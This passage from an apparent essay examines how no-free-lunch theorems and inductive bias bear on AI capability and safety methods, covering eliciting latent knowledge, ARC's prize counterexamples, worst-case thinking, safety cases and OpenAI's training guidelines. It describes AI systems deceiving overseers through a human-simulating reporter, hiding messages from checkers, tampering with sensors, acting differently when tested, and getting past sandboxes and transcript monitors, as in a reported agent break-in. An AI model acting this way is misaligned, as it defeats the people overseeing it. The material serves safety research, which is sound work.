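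MIRI then ranks rules by the range of structured environments in which they do well. Laplace's rule never detects that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, whereas people notice quickly. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours sequences generated by short programs, would eventually learn any such pattern, although no real computer can run it. A "general" rule in this sense is one that does well across worlds like ours. People can function on the Moon, which played no part in their evolution, because learning from experience works there too.

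I think this defeats Chollet's inference from the theorem. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and MIRI says that its reply addresses only the validity of his arguments. Chollet also described the AI systems of 2017 as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go. That was fair then, but language models have since scored high on ARC-AGI-1, his own test of whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet regards the test as very basic, and says in a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that passing it shows a degree of fluid intelligence above zero.

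### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

A later argument for scepticism comes from the theory of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They give her ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and the behaviour people show in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her method needs only a modest chance of finding a program of limited length that picks a suitable behaviour somewhat more often than a random choice would.

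They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve it in reasonable time once the situations become complex. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's impressive systems are "decoys".

The proof starts from another problem that is known to be hard. The task is to decide which of two things is true of a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could quickly find out by running it on the labelled strings and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Her method therefore cannot exist unless the hard problem is easy after all. Unlike in Wolpert's theorem, the examples may contain all the information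 she needs, but she lacks the time to find the pattern.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the labelled strings in the proof need not be related to human behaviour. The informal argument is about the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but the proof requires a method that works for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For instance, someone learning to predict human chess moves can assume that the players follow the rules.

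Guerzhoy checks the point by replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection that networks learned to classify more than a decade ago. Nothing else in the proof would change. The same proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that some distributions are hard to learn, which does not establish that human-like behaviour is one of them.

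One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out some algorithms whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such work. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the task may become much easier, and if they don't, it is no longer clear why the task matters. He objects that a proof that human-like AI can't be learned would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have proved that such AI can be learned.

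### Measuring the structure

The claim that our world is structured can be partly tested by measurement. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Nobody can compute this length in general, but compression gives an upper limit, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original. Random data almost never compress. A random string has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being the output of a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string.

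They compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB. The same method compressed a randomly shuffled version only to 836.7 MB, which means that much of the saving came from the order of the text rather than from a wasteful encoding. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB, against 9.69 GB when shuffled. If the reviews had been drawn uniformly at random, the probability of compressing them this far would have been below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

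Hardly anyone believed that book reviews were random, so it matters more whether learning methods favour the kinds of patterns found in real data. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, then trained convolutional networks, a type designed for photographs, to predict the labels. The networks predicted well, even though their built-in assumptions about images were wrong here because neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other.

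Another experiment tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on number sequences generated from small arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The researchers defined a sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it, and measured the probability GPT-3 gave to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

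GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, which could explain this preference. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested versions of an older model, GPT-2, whose parameters were still random. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols. The researchers measured the complexity of each sequence by, in effect, the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
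|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues stress that even untrained models are biased toward simple sequences. The difference is statistically beyond doubt because there were so many samples, but it is less than half a percent. On this test, nearly all of the bias in trained models came from training on text, which is itself highly structured.

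They also question the idea that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method. GoogLeNet, a small image classifier, scored 93.8% on the small dataset CIFAR-10 but 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. A bigger model, ViT, scored 72.0% and 81.1%. A combination that relied on the bigger model only as far as the data required scored 93.9% and 81.1%, matching the better model each time. On a third dataset, CIFAR-100, the combination did worse than GoogLeNet, scoring 72.0% to GoogLeNet's 75.2%.

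*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) generalises this. Wilson recommends a learner that can represent almost any function but prefers simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one of his examples, a polynomial of degree 15 is penalised for using its higher powers, so it fits a straight line when the data lie on one and curves only when a line would fit poorly. Across three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. A learner can thus do better than the uniform average over all possible problems without being confined to a narrow specialism, which Chollet's argument seemed to rule out. Wilson also uses long-established theorems that limit a network's error on new cases if the network fits its training data and compresses well, provided the new cases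 come from the same source as the training data.

None of this solves Hume's problem of induction, because the data people have collected so far are compressible, but only induction suggests that future data will be too. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real datasets. But bridge engineers also rely on steel continuing to behave as it has, and few people would call bridge design impossible for that reason.

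### Applying the reply to safety methods

If "it only has to work in our universe" is a good defence of general intelligence, it is also a good defence of general safety methods. A monitor for dangerous actions only has to handle the AI systems people build, which have similar architectures and learn from similar data, rather than every logically possible system. Someone who argues that AGI is feasible because the world is structured, but that alignment is hopeless because infinitely many misaligned functions fit the evidence, rejects equal weights in the first argument and relies on them in the second.

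In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes this charge against several groups. The essay begins with creationists who count the possible proteins, find that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They overlook that evolution proceeds by small steps and that working proteins resemble each other. Gyges finds the same mistake in sceptical uses of the no-free-lunch theorems, in van Rooij and colleagues' argument, and in the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone because most possible minds have goals hostile to ours. Guerzhoy's criticism of van Rooij and colleagues is more exact, because Gyges takes their core argument to be that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, when their theorem rests on the link to a hard problem, not on this count.

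The consistency test also applies to optimists. A structured world makes good safety methods possible, but a particular method may still have the wrong bias for it. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems that a learner cannot learn from unusual or adversarial cases on which a trained model fails. Their evidence is about which problems can be learned, while safety engineers worry mostly about failures in those unusual or adversarial cases.

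There is still a reasonable case for being more hopeful about intelligence than about safety, because developers get better feedback on intelligence. If a system wrongly forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, its developers can see the error tomorrow and correct it. If the system is wrong about what its operators would want in an emergency, the error won't show until an emergency happens. If such emergencies happen once in 30 years on average, a two-year trial has roughly a one-in-fifteen chance of including at least one. Errors about values can be even harder to notice, because if the people who rate a system's answers prefer flattery to the truth, their feedback will reinforce the error.

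After the coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1 in 1,002. If tails comes up next, the forecaster incurs a log loss of about 10 bits and continues with a slightly better estimate. But if tails stands for an irreversible disaster, there may be no later flips on which to use that estimate, and the forecaster's low average loss does little to make up for the disaster.

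Gyges reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2022 that AI capabilities generalise further than alignment and that goals have "unbounded degrees of freedom". Gyges calls this a better argument than the earlier ones but still a counting argument. I am not sure it has to be. One can read it as a claim that the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects unwanted goals, which does not assume that minds are drawn at random from the space of possible minds. Gyges's partial answer to this version is that developers train AI systems on human data, so what the systems learn is full of information about human concerns.

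Developers also get some feedback about safety and lack it for some kinds of competence. Users notice and report many harmful answers, so developers can correct some errors about values quickly. A system that has never run a continent's power grid has had no feedback on its competence at that job. Someone who relies on the argument therefore needs to say which error they have in mind, and why nobody would notice it before it caused damage.

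## The view that the theorems are a tool for finding hidden assumptions

People who hold the third view would demand that anyone who proposes a safety method state what it assumes and why that is likely to be true. They agree that the theorems do not refute any particular proposal. But evidence alone cannot settle the cases nobody has examined, so a critic who looks for a hidden assumption can be sure that one exists.

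The theorems guarantee that there is an assumption to find only when a method goes beyond its evidence. A formal proof that a division circuit is correct covers every input, although the engineers still assume that the factory makes the chip they designed. The theorems also don't identify the assumption or show that it is doubtful. A method might assume only that the laws of physics will stay the same.

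### The procedure

A critic can audit a safety proposal in six steps.

1. State the guarantee that the proposal offers, including how often it may fail.
2. State the environments in which the guarantee is supposed to hold.
3. Build an indistinguishable pair from those environments, so that the method must fail in at least one of the two.
4. Name the assumption that excludes the environment in which the method fails.
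5. Find out what supports this assumption, such as a measurement, a proof or a feature of the design.
6. Find out whether anything in the system pushes towards breaking it.

Step 3 still applies to a method that chooses at random, because such a method would fail at least half the time in one of the two environments.

Step 6 is there because an assumption can be true when tested and false later. A security camera that nobody has reason to tamper with will probably keep showing what is in front of it. But if an AI system earns a higher score whenever the camera shows a pleasing picture, the camera's past accuracy is much weaker evidence that it will stay accurate.

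### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem of this kind. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted picture doesn't show it, and the problem is to train the model to report what it represents.

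The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) uses the example of a diamond on a pedestal. Developers train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They want a direct translator, which answers according to what the predictor represents as having happened. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person looking at the camera picture would believe and answers with that. The two agree whenever the person would be right. But if a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

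Suppose there are ten scenarios, and people can check the true answer in eight of them. That leaves four possible ways to label the other two "there" or "gone". In both of those, a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect fake picture, so the translator answers "gone, gone" and the simulator answers "there, there". Both reporters answer correctly in all eight scenarios that people can check.

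A learner that prefers simple hypotheses might give each reporter a prior weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the reporter's shortest description in bits. If the simulator's description is 10 bits shorter, the prior favours it by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | simulator) / P(data | translator) = 1,024 × 1 = 1,024.

Each further example from the eight scenarios multiplies the odds by one, so they would still be 1,024 to 1 after a million more. If instead the translator's description were 10 bits shorter than the other, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the translator, and more data of this kind would not change that either.

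Data from one of the other two scenarios would change the odds quickly. Suppose a new sensor detects whether the diamond is there and is wrong 5% of the time. One reading of "gone" divides the odds by 19, to about 54 to 1. A second reduces them to about 3 to 1, and after a third they favour the translator by about 7 to 1. This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent and that the thief hasn't tampered with it too.

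The figure of 10 bits is invented, and either reporter could in fact be the simpler one. One reason to fear that it is the simulator is that the predictor may represent the world in terms quite unlike human ones. Translating those terms would take a long program, whereas the simulator needs only the camera picture and a model of human reasoning. The audit thus identifies a specific assumption, that training favours the translator. The eight checked scenarios cannot support this assumption, because both reporters fit them. The planner also searches for whatever looks best on camera, which makes it more likely to find scenarios in which the reporters give different answers.

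*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. In one of its examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs in code outside the training data. A system that finds the bugs and a system that predicts the engineer's verdict therefore both get perfect scores in training. The theorem states that if a training strategy does not favor any of the agents with the best possible score over the others, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict. The problem is worse if the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, because then only a system that copies the mistakes gets the best score.

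The theorem rules out certainty but does not give a probability for the bad outcome. It applies only to "indifferent" strategies, which excludes any strategy whose inductive bias favours honest systems. It also does not cover strategies that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the difficulty of translating between different descriptions, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a crucial part of the problem.

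### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it works poorly. ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win without solving the whole problem, but it had to handle every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions.

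The table lists four of the strategies, each with the bad reporter that ARC described in reply. The last column gives what a defender of the strategy would have to assume to rule out that reporter.

| Strategy | Reporter that survives it | Assumption that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | Uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the picture, and describes that world | Picking such a world is no simpler than reporting the true one |
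| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes little | Simulates the human, whose beliefs change more smoothly than the true answers | Small changes in the predictor's state mean small changes in the world |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Translates the predictor's old way of representing the world but simulates the human for a new one | Predictors never acquire a fundamentally new way of representing the world |
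| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Simulates the human, like most of the others | Training produces translators, and they agree more than simulators do |

The second strategy began with a story about a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, too fast for anyone watching to notice. The human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then abruptly "there", while the translator's answers hardly change. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes.

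In a longer exchange, several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are especially useful. The breaker first replied that a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Entrants could fix this by restricting the wording and demanding consistent answers. To defeat the improved version, the breaker had to suppose that a reporter could efficiently hide messages in its claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center regarded this as a substantive extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it. Proposals that the wording trick defeated received only honourable mentions. Under this scoring, a proposal can count as progress without being safe in every conceivable case.

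The old counterexamples are also useful against new methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and conditions it on that quality. Developers then rely on the model's latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would approve. Some contest entries similarly labelled training data by how careful the human judge was. ARC worried that a model might learn how each grade of judge behaves and then behave badly when given a grade that never occurred in training. No ideal evaluator has labelled data, so the method depends on the model extending the trend from poor oversight through good oversight to ideal oversight. Researchers could test part of this by withholding their best evaluators' judgments from training and checking whether the model predicts them. The test would not show whether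 the trend continues beyond the best available evaluators.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity contains information about what is true. These findings are stronger evidence that models have this knowledge than that training will produce a system that reports it.

### Christiano's reasons

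Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, explains why he works like this in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. Christiano would prefer an algorithm that works however those facts turn out, so he rejects a proposal as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or makes the system uncompetitive.

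He gives three practical reasons. It is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He can study simple toy cases, because an algorithm meant to work everywhere has to work there too. And an algorithm that survives a wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working with future systems whose design nobody knows yet.

In the discussion of the post, Christiano compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. He argued that programmers should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about data compression. A critic objected that misalignment should be expected by default, and that nobody knows how to write the code that would prevent it. Christiano accepted that insecure software is in a sense also the default, but replied that people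 can at least hope to rule out a failure so different from the intended behaviour, even in the worst case.

A story can be unlikely and still count, as long as it doesn't contradict anything known about the world. In one of his stories, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. He later found this inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He revised the story so that the AI's model of the world is simpler than ours or alien to it. This version didn't have the same flaw, so he went back to improving the algorithm. When a story does break a reasonable assumption about reality, he recommends stating the assumption and explaining exactly how it prevents the failure, which is the fourth step of the audit.

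Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought it perhaps 50% likely that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He did not expect a proof of safety. The best outcome he foresaw was a convincing argument and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story.

That outcome would itself rest on the assumption that the failures people can think of resemble the failures that can happen. Ten years without a counterexample is good evidence if the searchers are skilled and varied, but poor evidence if they share a blind spot. A related complaint is that Christiano's stories involve unrealistically simple minds. He answers that a technique that fails for simple minds is unlikely to work for complicated ones, though he grants that a technique could more plausibly work in the simple cases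 and fail in the complicated ones. Experiments are the obvious way to look for such failures, and he wants them to proceed alongside the theory.

### When a far-fetched counterexample counts

People often dismiss counterexamples like these as far-fetched. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the right response to them depends on why the critic assumed the worst case, and describes several reasons that people tend to confuse.

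Sometimes an opponent searches for the worst case. If a misaligned AI knows that ten people will inspect its plans for hidden dangers, it will probably find a plan whose dangers they miss. Such plans may be a tiny fraction of all plans, but their rarity helps only if they are too rare for the AI to find.

Rarity is a good defence when nothing is searching for the bad outcome. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, does not search for dangerous models. Shlegeris writes that if half the models it might produce are safe, the chance of a good outcome is one half, so the argument should be about how common the dangerous ones are. He admits that he confused this case with the hostile AI case until shortly before he wrote the post. Eliciting latent knowledge involves both cases. The chance that training produces a human simulator depends on what training favours, but once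 there is one, a planner may search for pictures that fool it.

Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a code that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure when nobody is listening. A critic who wants a general solution can admit that the counterexample is improbable and still ask for a method that handles it.

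Others want to work where they can make the most difference. Suppose the chance of success rises along a logistic curve as research progresses. The benefit of a little more research is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of disaster. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so someone who thinks the risk is low should still concentrate on the more dangerous possibilities. One commenter pointed out that this also depends on how many people already work on each possibility.

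Finally, many unlikely failures can add up to a large risk. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling the training data and poisons it, and guesses that there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt adds that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

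The researcher Mary Phuong suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on cases where they would go badly. An opponent who searches for weaknesses is a reason to believe things will go badly, as is evidence that bad outcomes are common. A cryptographer's wish for generality is only a reason to work on those cases. If a critic has only the second kind of reason, the counterexample may be an excellent research topic but a poor argument against using the method today.

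### Is the worst case too easy?

In a comment on Shlegeris's post, David Dalrymple argues in full that brute force already achieves the best possible worst-case performance. Suppose that one setting out of a million makes a machine safe, and the only way to recognise it is to try it. Every method that never repeats a setting needs a million tries in the worst case, so by that standard trying them in numerical order is as good as any other method. Now suppose an expert can list 1,000 settings that include the right one 90% of the time. Starting with the list takes about 50,500 tries on average, against about 500,000 for a random order. The worst case is still a million tries, so the benefit of the expert's knowledge shows up only in the average.

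Another commenter replied that people want an acceptable solution, and that the best worst-case performance is usually unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed, saying that doing as well as possible is usually easier in the worst case than on average, but that reaching a fixed standard is harder in the worst case, because a method's worst result cannot be better than its average one. He added that reaching a fixed standard in the worst case is typically impossible in machine learning.

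This distinction largely protects Christiano's method from the objection. He sets a fixed standard, the absence of egregious misalignment, and also requires the algorithm to be competitive, which rules out both an exhaustive search and a system that refuses every request. But the distinction makes his aim look more ambitious and explains why he has to exclude some environments by assumption.

Other standards fall between the worst case and the average. One is worst-case regret, which stays small for Laplace's rule on any sequence of coin flips when compared with the best fixed forecast. Dalrymple recommends more work on performance in all but the worst few per cent of cases, which is how engineers measure delays on large websites. This standard is less suitable for disasters than for websites, because the excluded cases may include the one that matters.

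The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later research has moved partly towards averages. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate should come from the model's parameters and be robust to adversaries. One guiding principle is that every network architecture has some estimator of this type that, averaged over random instances of the architecture, does at least as well as running the network on sampled inputs. A developer who relied on such an estimator would have to ask whether results for random networks also hold for trained ones.

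### Safety cases

Engineers in several dangerous industries already have a document for recording their assumptions, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" and "in a given context" correspond to the first two steps of the audit, since they require a tolerance for failure and a limited range of environments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

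OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends this to training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

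The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the company's guidelines, several of which protect a particular assumption. Under these guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this happens too often. Otherwise they would be assuming that the model behaves the same whether or not it notices. The guidelines also address the sixth step of the audit by keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and if graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, training would push the model towards hiding those signs.

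Other assumptions are harder to find. Suppose a safety case claims that a live monitor will detect any dangerous action by an agent in training and pause the run before it does harm. Two agents might leave identical transcripts even though one also sent data out through a service that the transcripts don't cover. The monitor has to treat both alike, so the claim depends on the transcripts recording every action that matters. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which supports their accuracy but doesn't show that they are complete. The guidelines also recommend attacking the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs) and every service the agent could reach, which gives better evidence of completeness.

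The arithmetic in a safety case can also contain a hidden assumption. Suppose that alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail to stop one dangerous action in 100. If the failures are independent, one in a million gets past all three. If the actions that defeat one safeguard also tend to defeat the others, the figure could be as high as one in 100. There is reason to expect the higher figure if a capable agent looks for a way past all three at once.

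OpenAI has already had to abandon one such assumption, that it could rely on sandboxes alone, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also states that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so depends heavily on security during research.

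Someone must have the power to act when a safety case is weak. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a recommendation that several senior managers review each case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a sound case for continuing a run would not show that the resulting model is safe to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), doubts that the proposals would be enough but thinks that developers would be far ahead of where they are now if they fully implemented them.

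### Counterexamples that defeat every method

The audit is easy to misuse. A critic may object to a monitor by imagining an agent that behaves perfectly until a date after every check, and then recommend a different method that the same agent would defeat. The objection may be correct, but it gives no reason to switch methods. The example of the agent with the unlogged service does give a reason to switch, because that agent defeats a monitor that reads only transcripts, but a monitor that also measures all network traffic could detect it.

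A counterexample that defeats every available method can still affect the choice between deploying the system with the best available safeguards and not deploying it at all. Its weight in that choice should depend on how likely the bad environment is and how much damage would result.

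## How much a restricted prior buys

Judging how likely a bad environment is requires a prior, and a uniform prior makes learning impossible. Anyone who claims that a safety method will probably work therefore has to restrict the prior, by excluding some environments or giving them less weight. How much this helps depends on the restriction and on whether the method has to search, predict or act.

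### When all search methods are equal

Ruling out some problems doesn't always make one search algorithm better than another. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* presents a theorem by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that gives the exact condition under which it does. When every function in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs produces a function that is also in the set.

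For example, a red team may know that exactly one of four prompts makes a model misbehave. This leaves four of the 16 possible functions, one for each prompt. Shuffling the values only moves the failure to another prompt, so the set is closed. The team has ruled out three quarters of all functions, yet every order of trying the prompts still takes 2.5 tries on average to find the failure. If the team then learns that prompt 4 is harmless, the set is no longer closed, because shuffling could move the failure to prompt 4. Trying prompt 4 last now takes two tries on average, while trying it first takes three.

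The theorem holds because a closed set consists of complete blocks, each containing every function with the same tally of values (here, three 0s and one 1). Within a block, the values already seen determine which values remain, but every arrangement of the remaining values over the untried points is equally likely. The average search time therefore depends only on the number of points and the number of targets. If n of 1,000 prompts are bad, finding the first bad one takes 1,001/(n + 1) tries on average, or about 500 tries when there is one bad prompt and about 100 when there are nine.

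In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count the closed sets. With two labels and three inputs, a function can have zero, one, two or three 1s, so the functions fall into four blocks. Any non-empty collection of blocks is closed, so there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 closed sets, out of 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. With four inputs, 31 out of 65,535 sets are closed, and with ten inputs, only about one in 10^305 is.

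These fractions are a poor argument that the theorem is irrelevant in practice. Treating them as probabilities assumes that the set of realistic problems was drawn uniformly from all possible sets, which is another uniform prior, this time over sets of problems. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that Igel and Toussaint raised the argument and then discarded it.

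A better argument is based on neighbouring inputs. Suppose each function in a set gives the risk of every dose of a drug. One function runs from 0 at the lowest dose to 10 at the highest, but no function in the set jumps by 10 between neighbouring doses. Shuffling that function's values across the doses can put the 0 next to the 10, which produces a function outside the set, so the set isn't closed under shuffling. Many realistic assumptions about gradual change have this effect.

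Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms perform equally well if and only if functions in the same block have the same probability. Real problems almost certainly violate this condition, but a violation guarantees only that some algorithm beats another by some measure, so Igel and Toussaint promise only a possible "free appetizer" and not a free lunch. The advantage is tiny if the probabilities within each block are nearly equal.

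### What a small class buys

For learning from examples, a standard bound puts a number on the gain. Let H be a finite hypothesis class that the learner fixes before seeing any data, and suppose that the learner outputs a member of H that fits all m examples. A hypothesis with an error rate above e fits one random example with probability below 1 − e, and fits all m with probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). Even if every hypothesis in H were this bad, the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples would be at most |H| exp(−em). Setting this equal to d, the acceptable probability of failure, gives

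m = (1/e) ln(|H|/d).

With this many examples, the learner's error is at most e with probability at least 1 − d.

If e and d are both 1%, a class of 2^100 hypotheses needs only about 7,400 examples, even though it has more than 10^30 members. That number doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are, and doubling the class adds only about 69 examples. But the class of all yes-or-no functions on 1,000 inputs has 2^1000 members, and for it the bound requires about 70,000 examples, 70 times the number of inputs. A learner able to get that many labels could look up the answer for every input, so the bound gives no guarantee about unseen inputs unless the class is restricted.

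Even with the restriction to the class of 2^100 hypotheses, lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a billion takes about 74 billion examples.

The guarantee requires that the truth lies in the class and that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use. If the truth lies outside the class, there may be no hypothesis that fits, but the learner will usually notice because its best hypothesis keeps making mistakes on the examples. If the second condition fails, nothing in the examples themselves reveals it. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions in testing, and no type of action is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing. Its error in use could be as high as 10%. If some types of action never occurred in testing, the bound puts no limit on its error in use.

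A developer can also use a small class to draw conclusions about inputs that nobody will sample. If the truth is a straight line modulo 19, any two examples determine it at all 19 inputs. This inference requires the truth to lie in the class. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had analysed its O-ring seals, but their models gave too little weight to how the seals would behave at launch temperatures outside the range of their data. Their margins of error did not reflect this omission, because a margin of error covers only the possibilities that a model includes.

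### Solomonoff induction

A learner doesn't have to exclude complicated hypotheses. It can give each hypothesis a prior weight w and demand more evidence for those with less weight. If the weights add up to at most one, the same bound applies with 1/w in place of |H|. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes 100 bits might have a weight of 2^(−100), so it needs about 7,400 examples for an error of 1%. One that takes 1,000 bits needs about 70,000.

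Solomonoff induction applies this idea to all computer programs. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so a short program is far more likely than a long one. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by averaging over the programs that could have produced the sequence so far, weighted by these probabilities.

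Ebtekar and colleagues explain why such an average predicts well. If a predictor has weight w, the average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it, so the average's total log loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the predictor's. If the best predictor has a weight of 2^(−100), the average's total loss is at most 100 bits higher, whether over a thousand predictions or a billion, and even if an adversary chooses the sequence. Evidence that real data are compressible gives some reason to expect that a fairly short program will be among the good predictors.

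No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can decide in general which other programs will ever produce output. For every predictor that a computer can run, there is another, about equally fast, that confidently predicts the opposite. On some sequences, the first predictor falls behind the second without limit. So even if we know the world is computable, any practical method must do badly in some computable worlds.

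### Simple functions that are hard to search

A preference for simplicity helps search less than it helps prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, assume that an unknown computer program generated the function to be searched. They weight each function f in proportion to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity.

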